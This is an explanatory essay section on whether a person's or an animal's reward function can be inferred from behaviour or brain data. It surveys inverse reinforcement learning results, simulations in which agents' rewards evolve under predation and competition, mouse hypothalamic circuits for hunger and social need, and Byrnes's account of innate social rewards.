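Everything so far assumes that we know how the forager turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure, clever or foolish, that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both R and p from it.

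The same honey gathering then fits at least three descriptions:

- The forager likes honey, dislikes stings and plans well.
- He hates honey, loves stings and always chooses the plan that is worst by his own lights. His reward function is −R, and his planner reverses whatever reward it receives.
- He wants nothing. His reward is zero everywhere, and his planner produces the same behaviour regardless of the reward.

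Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An assistant that tried to help the forager using only his behaviour as evidence could lose at least half as much as in the worst possible case. Observing him in more environments doesn't help, because a man who hates honey and plans backwards acts the same in every environment as a man who likes it. Asking him doesn't help either, because speech is also behaviour, and the man who hates honey and plans backwards would say he likes it.

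When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program can also produce the policy with a short extra step that applies the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pair with zero reward is about as simple as the policy, because it is just the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs.

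The other half of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is that the description most people would accept is more complicated than these. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They give examples to support this claim but present it as a conjecture. The comparison also depends on the programming language, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable one. But the problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the description most people would accept were very simple, the reversed one would be almost as simple, and its reward would be the opposite of everything the forager wants.

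Still, people constantly attribute wants and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's reward function. Their proof covers only behaviour, so it leaves open what brain recordings could add. A researcher who found a signal in the brain would still have to decide whether to call it reward.

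### Assumptions about human error

Most methods assume that people choose the best action or something close to it, with random errors. But people also err systematically. For example, they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and many avoid risks that a reward-maximiser would take. Researchers have built some of these tendencies into their models and estimated the errors and preferences together.

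A small mistake in the model of behaviour can produce a large mistake in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions under which the standard models tolerate error. They find that the models tolerate some kinds of error well, but that even a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong assumption about where actions lead, can make the inferred reward very wrong.

The last column of the table shows how this happens. An observer who believes that γ = 0.9 has no reason to reject those rewards, since at that discount factor they lead to walking and eating. Suppose the forager's discount factor is really 0.8, so the observer is wrong by only 0.1. With his original rewards, the forager would still walk and eat. With the rewards in the last column, he would walk to the patch and stand there until he starved, because resting there for ever has a total value of −25, while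 alternating between eating and walking has a total value of about −36.

Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which confirm that wrong models of human choice can cause large errors and show that better models reduce them. The approach can therefore improve, but Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a fully accurate model, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

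### Rewards fitted to real behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works well for predicting behaviour or assisting people in a familiar setting. Rawat and Rust describe a model that Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A model can recommend a good route without finding the real reason a driver dislikes hills.

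Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried to infer something closer to a social value. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each participant had 60 seconds to make onion soups, with the onions close to the stove. A second cook, secretly a computer program, had to walk farther for its onions and called for help. Participants could pass it an onion, but doing so took time and therefore lost them points. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14.

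The researchers then fitted a reward function to each group's play. Both functions gave a high reward for onions in one's own pot. The function fitted to Latino participants gave more reward than the one fitted to White participants for an onion on the bridge between the kitchens and for the other cook holding one. When artificial agents used these functions in six new kitchen layouts without further training, the "Latino" agent still assigned a higher value to sharing, relative to cooking, than the "White" agent did. It also gave away more money in a simulated donation game.

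This shows that a fitted reward can carry a tendency from one setting to another. It is weaker evidence that the fitted reward matches what the participants valued. The researchers chose which features could be rewarding, so if someone passed an onion to stop the calls for help, the method could not detect that motive. They also matched onions to money by hand, and no human participants played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have differed there. Participants who received help in the second round shared significantly more in the third, and a function fitted to the first round would have missed whatever changed in them.

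For animals, it may be possible to check an inferred reward against brain measurements. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates rewards for mice that explored an arena with no food or other explicit reward. The estimates correlated with the dopamine that other researchers had measured in the same animals. On the standard theory, though, dopamine signals the reward plus the change in value, which has the same form as a shaped reward whose potential is the animal's own value function. We would therefore expect a close match with dopamine if the method had recovered a shaped version of the mouse's reward instead of the reward itself.

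Other researchers no longer assume a single reward function. According to *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025), several recent studies explain animal and human behaviour as the result of multiple hidden goals. That may be more realistic, but it leaves more unknowns to estimate from the same behaviour.

### Evolution as a source of assumptions

Knowledge of evolution could supply some of the missing assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the idea that apparent biases were the best use of limited brainpower in ancestral environments. If so, we would know what kind of planner to expect. They think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which is certainly false. The framework of Singh and colleagues avoids this objection but requires a description of how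 human ancestors learned.

Even without that description, evolution counts against the forager who hates honey and plans backwards, because it is hard to see how he could have evolved. If his ancestors pursued what they found rewarding, all their drives and their planner would have had to reverse at the same moment. Either change alone would have produced animals that avoid food and seek injury. Once he existed, natural selection would not eliminate him, because he eats as much as the rational forager and leaves as many children. Selection cannot favour one inner arrangement over another if both always produce the same behaviour.

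A lineage might instead have been reversed from the start, with a signal that falls when the animal eats and a learning process that tends to lower it. We would call that signal a cost. So evolutionary history rules out the anti-rational reading, provided we agree to use "reward" for what learning tends to increase. The same history makes it unlikely that the forager is rational about honey and anti-rational about stings, because he would need a separate planner for each.

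The forager who wants nothing is also implausible. A fixed list of movements would fail because the hives are in different trees each generation. A more flexible habit would have to change in response to honey and stings, and whatever changed it would function as a reward.

None of this rules out shaping. Foragers with the rewards in any column of the table harvest the same food and, other things equal, raise the same number of children. A lineage can also move between columns in small steps without dying out. The potential of the patch can rise from 5 to 5.1 and then to 5.2 without changing what a forager who plans perfectly does, so a population could drift a long way from its original rewards.

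Selection may favour particular potentials for a forager who plans badly. If he considers only the next moment, his original rewards give him no reason to leave camp, since walking and resting both give 0. If the potential equals the true long-run value of each place, about 4.74 for the camp and 5.26 for the patch, then walking and eating both give 0, while resting gives −0.47 in camp and −0.53 at the patch. He now behaves perfectly without thinking further ahead. Evolution could therefore have given short-sighted ancestors a dislike of idleness that far-sighted ones would not have needed. Or, by Wiewiora's result, it could have given ancestors who learned from experience an inborn expectation about which places are good, and their descendants would behave the same way as those who inherited the dislike.

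## Simulated populations whose reward functions evolve

Researchers can rerun evolution in a simulated population, which they can't do for humans, and see whether the same rewards evolve when only the random numbers change. They can also read each agent's reward function directly instead of inferring it from behaviour that many different rewards would explain.

Singh and colleagues searched for the optimal reward function by scoring every candidate and keeping the best. In nature, animals that find enough food tend to live and breed, so their reward functions become more common without anyone scoring them.

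### Birth and death without a score

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, built a simulation that works this way. Its agents are circles that push themselves around a walled, two-dimensional world in search of food. Each item of food gives an agent one unit of energy. Living and moving use energy, so an agent has to eat at least once every 500 to 1,000 steps. At each step, an agent with more energy is more likely to have a child and less likely to die. The risk of death also rises with age.

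An agent reproduces alone, giving its child 40 per cent of its energy and a copy of its reward function with random changes. The child inherits nothing that the parent has learned. Its neural network starts with random connections, so it must learn to steer and eat by reinforcement learning.

The reward at each step is

r = w_food · n + 0.01 · w_act · |a|

where n is the number of food items the agent has just eaten and |a| is how hard it is pushing. Only the two weights, w_food and w_act, evolve. They start close to zero, so the first agents want almost nothing. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for about ten million steps or 300 to 400 generations each.

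In all five runs, nearly every agent ended up with a positive weight on food, usually above 4. Mutation alone would have produced a mix of positive and negative weights, so selection must have favoured a liking for food.

The weight on movement was less predictable. In three runs agents evolved a mild dislike of moving, as we might expect since it costs energy, but in the other two they evolved a strong liking for it. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that this liking helps newborns by making them explore before they have ever eaten, much as the animals in Singh and colleagues' simulations benefited from opening empty boxes. Once an agent knows how to find food, the same liking wastes energy. A liking that faded with age might do better, but the weights in this model stay fixed for life.

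The rewards that evolved also depended on where the food was and how easy it was to find. When the food kept moving from one corner of the world to the next, agents in all five runs mostly evolved a dislike of movement, although they ate about as much and lived about as long as before. When the world was smaller and food was easy to find, agents lived for about 120,000 steps on average instead of about 6,300, and the rewards hardly evolved. Agents with poor reward functions could survive there, so selection on the reward functions was weak.

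Kanagawa and Doya also added a second kind of food that agents could distinguish from the ordinary kind. When it supplied only a fifth of the usual energy, the reward weight on it ended up anywhere from negative to positive. When it was poisonous and drained energy, the weight was positive in most runs. The agents that liked the poison survived because they liked ordinary food even more. A biologist who inferred that such an agent's ancestors must have benefited from everything it likes would be wrong about the poison.

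### Prey that fear predators and prey that like them

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators, which can eat only prey and gain 60 per cent of the energy their victim had stored. Both species inherit reward functions of the form

r = w_eat · n + 0.01 · w_act · m + 0.1 · w_prey · s_prey + 0.1 · w_pred · s_pred

Here n is the number of items or prey eaten, and m is how hard the agent is pushing, as a fraction of the maximum. The terms s_prey and s_pred measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 (none in range) to 1 (touching). For a prey animal, a negative w_pred works like fear, and a positive w_prey makes being near other prey rewarding.

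A prey animal with w_pred = −20, a typical value in one of the runs, receives a reward of 0.1 × (−20) × 0.5 = −1 on every step that it sees a predator at a closeness of 0.5. It can stop the negative reward by getting away or just by turning round, because its distance sensors cover only a 120-degree arc in front of it. Turning round is usually a good first step in running away.

Fear of predators has to be innate here because animals can't learn it within their lifetimes. The formula contains no penalty for getting caught, and a caught animal dies, so it has no later steps in which to learn.

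Kanagawa and Doya again did five runs of 10.24 million steps, each with a different random seed. The prey went through 473 to 501 generations but the predators only 47 to 59, since a predator needs about ten times as much energy to breed. In the run whose population history they show, the two populations rose and fell in cycles of roughly a million steps.

Prey evolved a liking for food and for movement in every run. In three of the five runs, most of them also evolved a fear of predators. In the other two (seeds 2 and 4), most prey found the sight of a predator rewarding, and the prey also evolved a strong liking for company. Kanagawa and Doya hypothesize that living in groups made it less necessary for each animal to avoid predators by itself.

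The predators' rewards differed between the same runs. In most runs predators evolved a liking for the sight of prey, as expected of a hunter. In seeds 2 and 4 this liking stayed near zero, perhaps because prey that approach predators are easy to find. Predators in nearly all runs also liked the sight of other predators, which could lead them to places with more prey.

### Two lineages in one world

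In the run with seed 1, the prey's family tree split after about five million steps into a lineage that mostly liked seeing predators and a lineage that feared them. Kanagawa and Doya measured how the two behaved from six million steps on. The fearless lineage lived in larger groups. Members of the fearful lineage were more often alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came near. The fearful lineage became the larger of the two between eight and nine million steps. Both kinds of prey also coexisted in the other runs, in different proportions.

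These are real differences in motive. The shaped rewards that leave a forager's behaviour unchanged are cancelled by later penalties, but the fearless prey kept the reward they got for being near a predator.

It is less certain that grouping protected the fearless lineage. The measurements show that its members stayed together, but not that predators caught fewer of them. A liking for predators might have spread because it was useful, or it might have come along with a useful liking for company. To find out, researchers could give prey from either lineage the other's taste for company and count how many survive.

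Asexual reproduction probably made the split easier to maintain. Each child inherits all four weights from a single parent, so a liking for company and a lack of fear are passed on together. If the two lineages could interbreed, some children would inherit neither the liking for company nor the fear, so they would have no group to protect them and no motive to flee. Humans reproduce sexually, so two such combinations of motives would be harder to keep separate in a human population.

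Even so, the differences between seeds are a problem for anyone who hopes to infer motives from ancestral conditions. Each run had the same physics, food supply and rules of birth and death. Kanagawa and Doya wrote these conditions and knew them exactly, but could not have deduced from them whether a given prey animal would fear predators. Missing facts about human ancestors are therefore only part of the difficulty, because the same environment can produce different rewards by chance.

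### Stronger predators, more food and stationary pits

Kanagawa and Doya then varied the width of the predators' mouths, which determines how accurately a predator must aim, and the rate at which food grew back. In a separate world, they replaced the predators with stationary pits, and an agent lost 10 units of energy each time it collided with one.

| Change to the environment | Reward for seeing the danger | Reward for seeing other prey |
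|---|---|---|
| Predators with larger mouths | More negative | More positive |
| Less food than in the standard setting | Little change | More often negative |
| More food than in the standard setting | Mostly positive | Less often negative |
| Pits instead of predators | Positive in all five runs | Negative in all five runs |

Prey that faced better hunters evolved to like company more, while prey that faced hunger evolved to prefer being alone, presumably because companions eat the same food.

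The results for fear are harder to explain. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that scarce food did not increase fear because it also reduced the average number of predators from about 23 to 18. By that reasoning, plentiful food should have increased fear, since it raised the number of predators to about 25, but prey in that setting were the least fearful of all. With plentiful food, one of the species also often died out, and the comparison uses only the 5 of 13 runs in which both survived, so it leaves out rewards that lead to a population crash.

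In most runs with the largest-mouthed predators, the predators' weight on eating became negative, even though prey were their only food. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a large-mouthed predator catches plenty of prey without being rewarded for eating, and that a dislike of eating keeps it from wiping out its food supply. In one run, which they left out of the comparison, the predators had strong positive weights on eating and on seeing prey. The prey population collapsed, and the predators then starved. If this explanation is right, even the safest prediction from evolutionary theory, that animals will find food rewarding, can fail when eating too much destroys the supply. But there were few runs and only about 50 generations of predators, so chance may also have played a large part.

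Because the agents evolved no fear of pits, Kanagawa and Doya suggested that fear evolves mainly in response to predators. But their pits differed from predators in several ways. The pits didn't move or multiply, and some agents survived three or four collisions with them. Food piled up around the pits, so agents that liked the sight of them found more to eat. A fairer test would use pits that kill at the first touch and have no food nearby.

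The agents also had no reward signal for injury. An animal that survives a fall can normally learn from the pain, but these agents had only the four rewards that the researchers had chosen, and none of them registered energy loss. Selection could set the strength of each reward, but it could not add a fifth or make one reward depend on another, for example by making a hungry animal less afraid.

### Evolved rewards for cooperation

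Wang and colleagues used two five-player video games to let agents evolve a desire for others to do well, which is very different from liking company. Unlike in the birth-and-death design, the researchers scored the agents, and copies of successful agents kept what the originals had learned.

In the game Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody leaves it to clean a polluted water supply, which earns the cleaner nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so greedy players soon leave everyone with less. Each agent got one reward for the apples it collected and a second that depended on how many apples it and the other players had recently received. The second reward was calculated by a small neural network whose connection strengths evolved.

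Without the additional reward, groups collected almost no apples in Cleanup and about 400 per game in Harvest. Rewards that evolved separately for each agent helped little when agents were matched at random, but helped a great deal when Wang and colleagues matched agents by how cooperative they had recently been, for instance by time spent cleaning. Matching agents by cooperativeness had no effect when their rewards did not evolve.

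Wang and colleagues also found a solution that worked with random matching. All five players in a game shared one reward network, but each kept its own policy. They selected policies by how well the individual did and reward networks by how well the whole group did. These groups did as well as those matched by cooperativeness. Sharing a reward network is in effect the extreme case of matching similar players. Players with a selfish reward network couldn't exploit players with a generous one because they were never in the same game.

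The best shared networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for the network to reward players when others received rewards. In Harvest, the network combined two strong, opposing responses to others' rewards, perhaps because players also needed to stop one another from taking too much. This agrees with the economic theory, in which the motive that evolves depends on the game.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared reward network could represent a cultural norm, which spreads when groups that follow it prosper. If so, the simulation is at least as relevant to what people learn to value as to what they inherit. In the simulation, every player knows exactly how well the others are doing. Real people can hide their harvest, but Wang and colleagues leave deception for later work.

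In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) wrote concern for relatives directly into the reward. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times the other player's payoff, where h is the fraction of genes they share. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Helping then changes the helper's reward by hb − c, so it is worthwhile when hb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. If c is 1 and b is 2, an agent should help a player who shares three quarters of its genes, which raises its reward by 0.5, but not one who shares a third, which would lower it by 0.33.

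In one test, 64 agents, one for each combination of six two-valued genes, learned to do roughly this. They could recognise individual opponents but had no direct information about anyone's genes. Without the added concern for relatives, they all refused to help.

However, the reward in this experiment did not evolve. Hamilton's rule follows from the reward formula by simple arithmetic, so the result shows that learners can act on such a reward, not that selection would produce it. Rosseau and colleagues propose a larger world with births, deaths and mutations as future work, but researchers would still design the agents' reward.

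### Mothers who revise their children's rewards

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tried a faster way to change a reward function than random mutation. His simulated animals, called Ents, eat plants and have two parents, but inherit their rewards only from their mother. If she has collected more reward from some source than she expected to by her age, her child inherits a slightly higher reward for that source and a higher expectation of it. If she has collected less, both are lower.

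Bailey chose the starting rewards by hand, including 1 for producing a child, 0.3 for food and 0.3 for picking up a coin, which is useless to an Ent. With fixed rewards and fixed behaviour, populations survived when up to 30 new coins appeared every ten seconds. At 50 or more, they always died out because the Ents collected coins when they should have been eating or breeding.

He then gradually increased the supply to more than 100 coins every ten seconds. All 20 populations that could learn but could not change their rewards or their bodies died out. They lasted about 50 per cent longer than populations with fixed behaviour and collected more coins, but they were still learning to pursue the same rewards. When mothers could revise the rewards, 18 of 22 populations survived, and the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04.

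When coins supplied energy and made breeding more likely, the reward for them rose to the maximum of 1 in all 12 populations. When coins were mildly poisonous, 9 of 12 populations lost interest in them in time to survive. When the poison was stronger and the supply of coins grew faster, none of the 12 did.

These populations adapted within about a hundred maximum lifespans, but not by natural selection on random mutations. Mothers passed on what had worked well for them, which is more like a parent teaching a child what to value. All Ents also share a single learned policy, so a child's revised rewards slightly change the whole population's behaviour, which Bailey compares to a majority vote. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how genes came to encode human drives, but better evidence that rewards can follow a changing environment when each generation adjusts them for the next.

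Bailey also argues that an observer who knew the final reward function exactly could still be wrong about why it evolved. He imagines a population whose reward for eating rises to the maximum while every other reward falls. The observer might conclude that these animals badly needed food, even if they were actually short of space and their appetite helped by starving out a species that competed with them for it.

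### Competition can build abilities without changing motives

Many accounts of human evolution hold that competition and cooperation among people shaped human nature. The claim could be about people's abilities or their desires, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explains how competition builds abilities. Someone playing Go alone, trying to surround as much of the board as possible, would do best to line the edge with stones, and would then have nothing left to learn. With an opponent, Go has occupied millions of people for thousands of years. Whenever one player improves, the other faces a new problem, and solving it creates a new problem for the first. Leibo and colleagues call this self-generated series of challenges an autocurriculum.

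An autocurriculum doesn't always keep improving players' skill. In rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle through the same three strategies for ever. A program that learns by playing against itself can also forget how to beat its older versions, so designers usually make it practise against many of them. With that precaution and a rich enough game, skill can grow for a long time. Leibo and colleagues mention a theory that human intelligence grew in this way, as people who wanted to climb their group's hierarchy had to outwit increasingly clever rivals.

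None of this requires the reward to change. AlphaZero discovered and discarded chess openings throughout its training, but its reward for winning never changed. Human ancestors could likewise have become far better at bluffing and forming alliances while still wanting the same food, safety and status.

In the predator simulations, by contrast, the inherited rewards changed a great deal. Skills could not accumulate in the genes across generations, because every newborn started with an untrained network. The best evidence that other agents caused some of the change in rewards is the reward for company, which was usually positive in the world with predators and always negative in the world with pits. The predators' rewards are also some evidence, since predators evolved to like the sight of prey in every run except the two where prey liked the sight of predators. With only five runs, that could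 be a coincidence.

The simulations suggest that competition can shape motives, but they are much too simple to show which motives it gave people. The prey cannot recognise one another, return a favour, raise young or copy a neighbour. The only social information they have is one number for how close the nearest prey animal is.

They also evolved for only 500 generations, which would be 12,500 years at 25 years per human generation. The fearful lineage in seed 1 was still gaining on the fearless one late in the run, so with more time all five populations might have ended up with the same motives. Human ancestors evolved for far longer, but their climate, prey and neighbours kept changing, and a population slowly converging on the best motives for one set of conditions may not reach them before the conditions change.

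## Brain circuits that compute innate rewards

The reward function of a simulated prey animal is four numbers that a researcher can print out. The closest equivalent in a living brain is a set of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, deep brain structures that look much the same in mice and people. Neuroscientists have linked some of these groups to particular primary rewards, and in mice they can switch a group on or off and watch how the animal's behaviour changes.

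### Hunger

In the arcuate nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, AgRP neurons promote eating and POMC neurons suppress it. In 2011, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson used optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons sensitive to light, to activate AgRP neurons in well-fed mice. The mice began to eat within minutes. Betley and colleagues reported in 2015 that mice avoid places where experimenters have activated these neurons, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant, like hunger.

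AgRP neurons respond to chemical signals that depend on how much energy the body has. The genome can therefore specify the whole hunger drive, from the signals to the neurons to their effect on behaviour, without the animal needing a concept of calories.

### The need for company

Social contact leaves no obvious chemical trace in the blood, so it is harder to see how an animal could have an innate need for it. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, looked for such a need in adult female mice. They housed sisters alone for up to five days and then reunited them for ten minutes. Like thirst, the need grew with deprivation and could be satisfied quickly. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time she spent with her sister, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need that had built up over five days.

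In the medial preoptic nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus, the researchers found neurons that fired while a mouse was alone and stopped when her sister arrived. They called these isolation neurons. Other neurons, which they called reunion neurons, did the reverse. In The Transmitter, Catherine Dulac, who led the study, compares the pair to the opposed hunger neurons and describes both as a kind of counter.

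The researchers then used light to switch on the isolation neurons of mice that lived in groups, and these mice sought more contact. When the light was on before a meeting instead of during it, the mice sought more contact in the meeting if the light had been on longer. They also avoided a chamber where the light came on. When the researchers switched off the same neurons in isolated mice, those mice were less interested in their sisters.

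Activating the reunion neurons had much the same effect as a visit. Isolated mice sought less contact and preferred the chamber where the stimulation happened. If these neurons alone ended the need for contact, switching them off should have made isolated mice seek more of it, but it did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the cells, or that the brain has other satiety signals.

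The researchers removed one sense at a time to find out how a mouse detects company. Blind mice sought as much contact after isolation as sighted ones, and mice that could not detect pheromones also behaved normally. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider sought as much contact afterwards as mice that had been alone. Isolated mice given a drug that dulls touch took longer to satisfy their need for company.

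For isolated mice, running through a tunnel lined with soft cloth could partly substitute for contact with a sister. After 30 runs, they sought less contact, whereas running through a bare tunnel had no such effect. In brain recordings, the cloth reduced activity in more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and increased it in about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons.

The innate trigger therefore seems to be soft touch, which was a good proxy for company as long as other mice were the main soft things that brushed against a mouse. Someone who listed this drive only as a "need for company" would have described its purpose but would not have predicted the effect of the cloth. But the trigger may differ even among mice, since isolated mice of another strain, which sought less company in general, showed no preference for the cloth tunnel.

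Genes affect how strong the need is. All six strains in the study sought more contact after isolation, but the increase was much larger in some strains than in others. The increase does not seem to be a general response to stress, because the differences between strains did not match their known sensitivity to stress.

The evidence in people is less direct because nobody can switch human isolation neurons on and off. Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave company* describes an experiment in which people who spent ten hours alone in a room reported craving company. When they looked at pictures of people laughing together, a brainstem region rich in dopamine neurons responded. The same region responded when fasting people looked at pictures of food. The claim that people have the same circuit rests on the similarity between these responses and on how similar the deep brain looks across mammals.

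### Reading rewards from dopamine

A drive in the hypothalamus can influence an animal's learning through the dopamine system. If dopamine carries the prediction error δ, as the standard theory holds, the hypothalamus would supply part of the reward r in that error, and learning would supply the values V. Brain scans show similar error signals in the human ventral striatum.

Liu and colleagues found that the reunion neurons send many connections to the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons, so they could plausibly influence dopamine release. Dopamine rose in a part of the ventral striatum when isolated mice met their sisters. When the researchers slowed the removal of dopamine there, the mice sought even more contact. A signal that the need for contact had been met should have reduced contact, so dopamine and the reunion neurons seem to have different functions.

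Such a recording doesn't directly show the reward, because a burst of dopamine can have more than one cause. Suppose a mouse expects nothing, so V = 0, and meeting her sister produces an error of 6. The meeting itself may have a reward of 6, or it may have no reward but she has learned that it leads to touch worth 6. Waiting for the touch doesn't tell us which, because the error is then 0 in both cases. Either the touch brings no reward, or it brings the reward she expected and the error is 6 − 6 = 0.

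An experimenter could distinguish these two possibilities by preventing the touch. Dopamine should then dip if the mouse expected touch to be rewarding, and stay level if she had already received the whole reward. Recording dopamine is therefore much more informative when researchers also control what happens next, which is easier with mice in a cage than with people in ordinary life.

Mineault and colleagues list four ways in which the brain's rewards differ from the textbook kind, and the mouse experiments illustrate all of them. The rewards are internal, which is why shining light into the hypothalamus can have some of the effects of a visit from another mouse. They have many parts, and these parts interact. For example, mice ate less when Liu and colleagues stimulated the connections from the isolation neurons to the arcuate nucleus. The rewards also depend on need, so an hour with a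 sister is worth more to a mouse after five days alone.

They also change over a lifetime. Kay Tye, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told Knowable Magazine that male mice become antisocial after two weeks alone, while females become increasingly social. Researchers do not yet know why. An estimate of a male's need for company on his second day alone could have the wrong sign two weeks later.

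### The roadmap's verdict

In 2024, Mineault and colleagues called inferring the brain's objectives "promising yet challenging". They found surprisingly little research on how the brain encodes innate rewards. Most human studies use simple gambling or money tasks, which isolate one mechanism and reveal little about drives such as affection. Inverse reinforcement learning has worked mainly for small problems. Mineault and colleagues think it could do better if researchers combined it with dopamine recordings, which few had tried.

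They also assessed a method that starts from tasks instead of reward. Researchers train artificial networks on different tasks, compare each network's internal activity with brain recordings, and infer that the brain is solving the task whose network matches best. This has taught neuroscientists a lot about vision and hearing, but it is bad at distinguishing objectives because, as with behaviour, several objectives fit the same data. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of English speakers listening to podcasts. Scores on a standard set of comparisons for vision have barely risen in six years.

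The roadmap lists social instincts, affection and parental care among the rewards that scientists understand poorly. Since then, Liu and colleagues have mapped one social drive in detail by stimulating and silencing specific cells. These experiments test causes, which matching networks to recordings cannot do. But this drive involves touch, which has its own sensory neurons, unlike many things that people care about.

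### The grounding problem

Suppose a cousin tells our forager that the best climber in the camp admires him, and he is delighted. If the delight is innate, some circuit laid down by his genes must have responded to the belief "she admires me". It is hard to see how it could:

1. The forager's belief is a pattern of activity in his cortex, the outer part of the brain, where most concepts form.
2. He learned the concepts in it, including who she is, what climbing is and what admiration is. Which neurons represent them depends on his experience, so the same belief will involve different neurons in another person.
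3. His genome was complete before any of these patterns existed. It could not contain an instruction to release dopamine when one particular pattern appears.
4. No sense organ can stand in for the belief. He might learn of her admiration from a glance or from gossip, or work it out an hour later from a remark that had puzzled him.

This is called the symbol grounding problem, because something has to connect the learned pattern to an innate response.

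The genome's limited capacity makes the problem worse. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. Mineault and colleagues say the brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection ends would be some 600,000 times larger than the genome. Most of the wiring must therefore come from general rules and learning. But a larger genome would not solve the grounding problem, because it would still be fixed before the forager learned anything.

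Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it is a mystery how the genome makes people care about social standing. He said a desire for food that smells good is easy to explain, because a smell is a chemical and the genome can connect smell sensors to dopamine neurons. No sensor detects social standing, so the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. People still care about it very reliably, including people with serious mental conditions, and Sutskever thinks the desire evolved quite recently.

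One solution he offered was that evolution might have marked a location in the brain where activity counts as rewarding, since brain regions are in roughly the same place in most people. He then rejected this idea because some children lose half of their brain to surgery, and the usual regions develop in the remaining half. This is a good argument against a fixed location in the cortex, but it doesn't rule out an innate circuit deeper in the brain, since these operations spare the hypothalamus and brainstem.

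### Byrnes's hypothesis

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out almost blank, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which the genome specifies in detail. He places innate rewards in the steering subsystem. Mineault and colleagues cite his rough estimate that 96 per cent of the brain learns from scratch. They also note that most genetically distinct types of brain cell are outside the cortex, as we might expect if the genome specifies those regions in more detail.

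He introduces the mechanism using spiders as an example. The brainstem can have an innate detector for small skittering shapes. The detector will miss some spiders and react to some centipedes, but the genome can build it because it relies only on simple patterns of shape and movement. It cannot respond to someone telling you that a spider is behind you.

*Reward Function Design* argues that an animal's fear of unseen spiders would not last if its value function, but not its reward function, generalised from seen spiders to unseen ones. The penalty would stop as soon as the animal shut its eyes, so it would learn that unseen spiders are harmless. Similarly, the prey in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation could escape their penalty by turning round until the predator was out of view.

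Byrnes therefore proposes a predictor that links learned concepts to reward. It takes in cortical activity and learns to predict when the innate detector will fire. Each time the detector fires, the predictor adjusts to respond more strongly to whatever the cortex was representing at that moment. After enough encounters with spiders, it also responds to the word "spider" or to a web in a dark corner. Because its output connects to the same innate reaction as the detector, the thought of a spider is enough to produce a penalty. The genome only has to specify the predictor's wiring, not which cortical patterns will come to mean "spider".

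If a spider appears while the forager is daydreaming about honey, the predictor could learn to make him afraid of honey. Byrnes suggests that the detector also draws his attention to the spider, which ends the daydream, and that this predictor learns only while he is paying attention to what he sees.

For social rewards, the innate detectors respond to other people's faces, voices, gait and touch. A predictor extends this response to people one is only thinking about. Byrnes calls the combined signal a "thinking of a conspecific" flag, where a conspecific is another member of the same species.

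The steering subsystem also needs a signal of what the other person feels. Byrnes proposes another predictor, which learns how the forager's cortex represents feeling good or bad during his own pleasures and pains. When he notices his daughter, the flag turns his attention away from his own body, and for a fraction of a second his cortex represents feelings that fit what he is looking at. If she is laughing, the predictor signals pleasure, and because the flag is on, the steering subsystem treats the pleasure as hers.

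The reward then depends on who the other person is and how much the encounter matters. We can write it roughly as

reward = importance × friendliness × the other's apparent pleasure

where friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Let his daughter's laughter show a pleasure of 2. With a friendliness of 1 and an importance of 3, the forager gets a reward of 6. The same laughter from an enemy, with a friendliness of −1, gives −6, and the enemy's pain would be rewarding.

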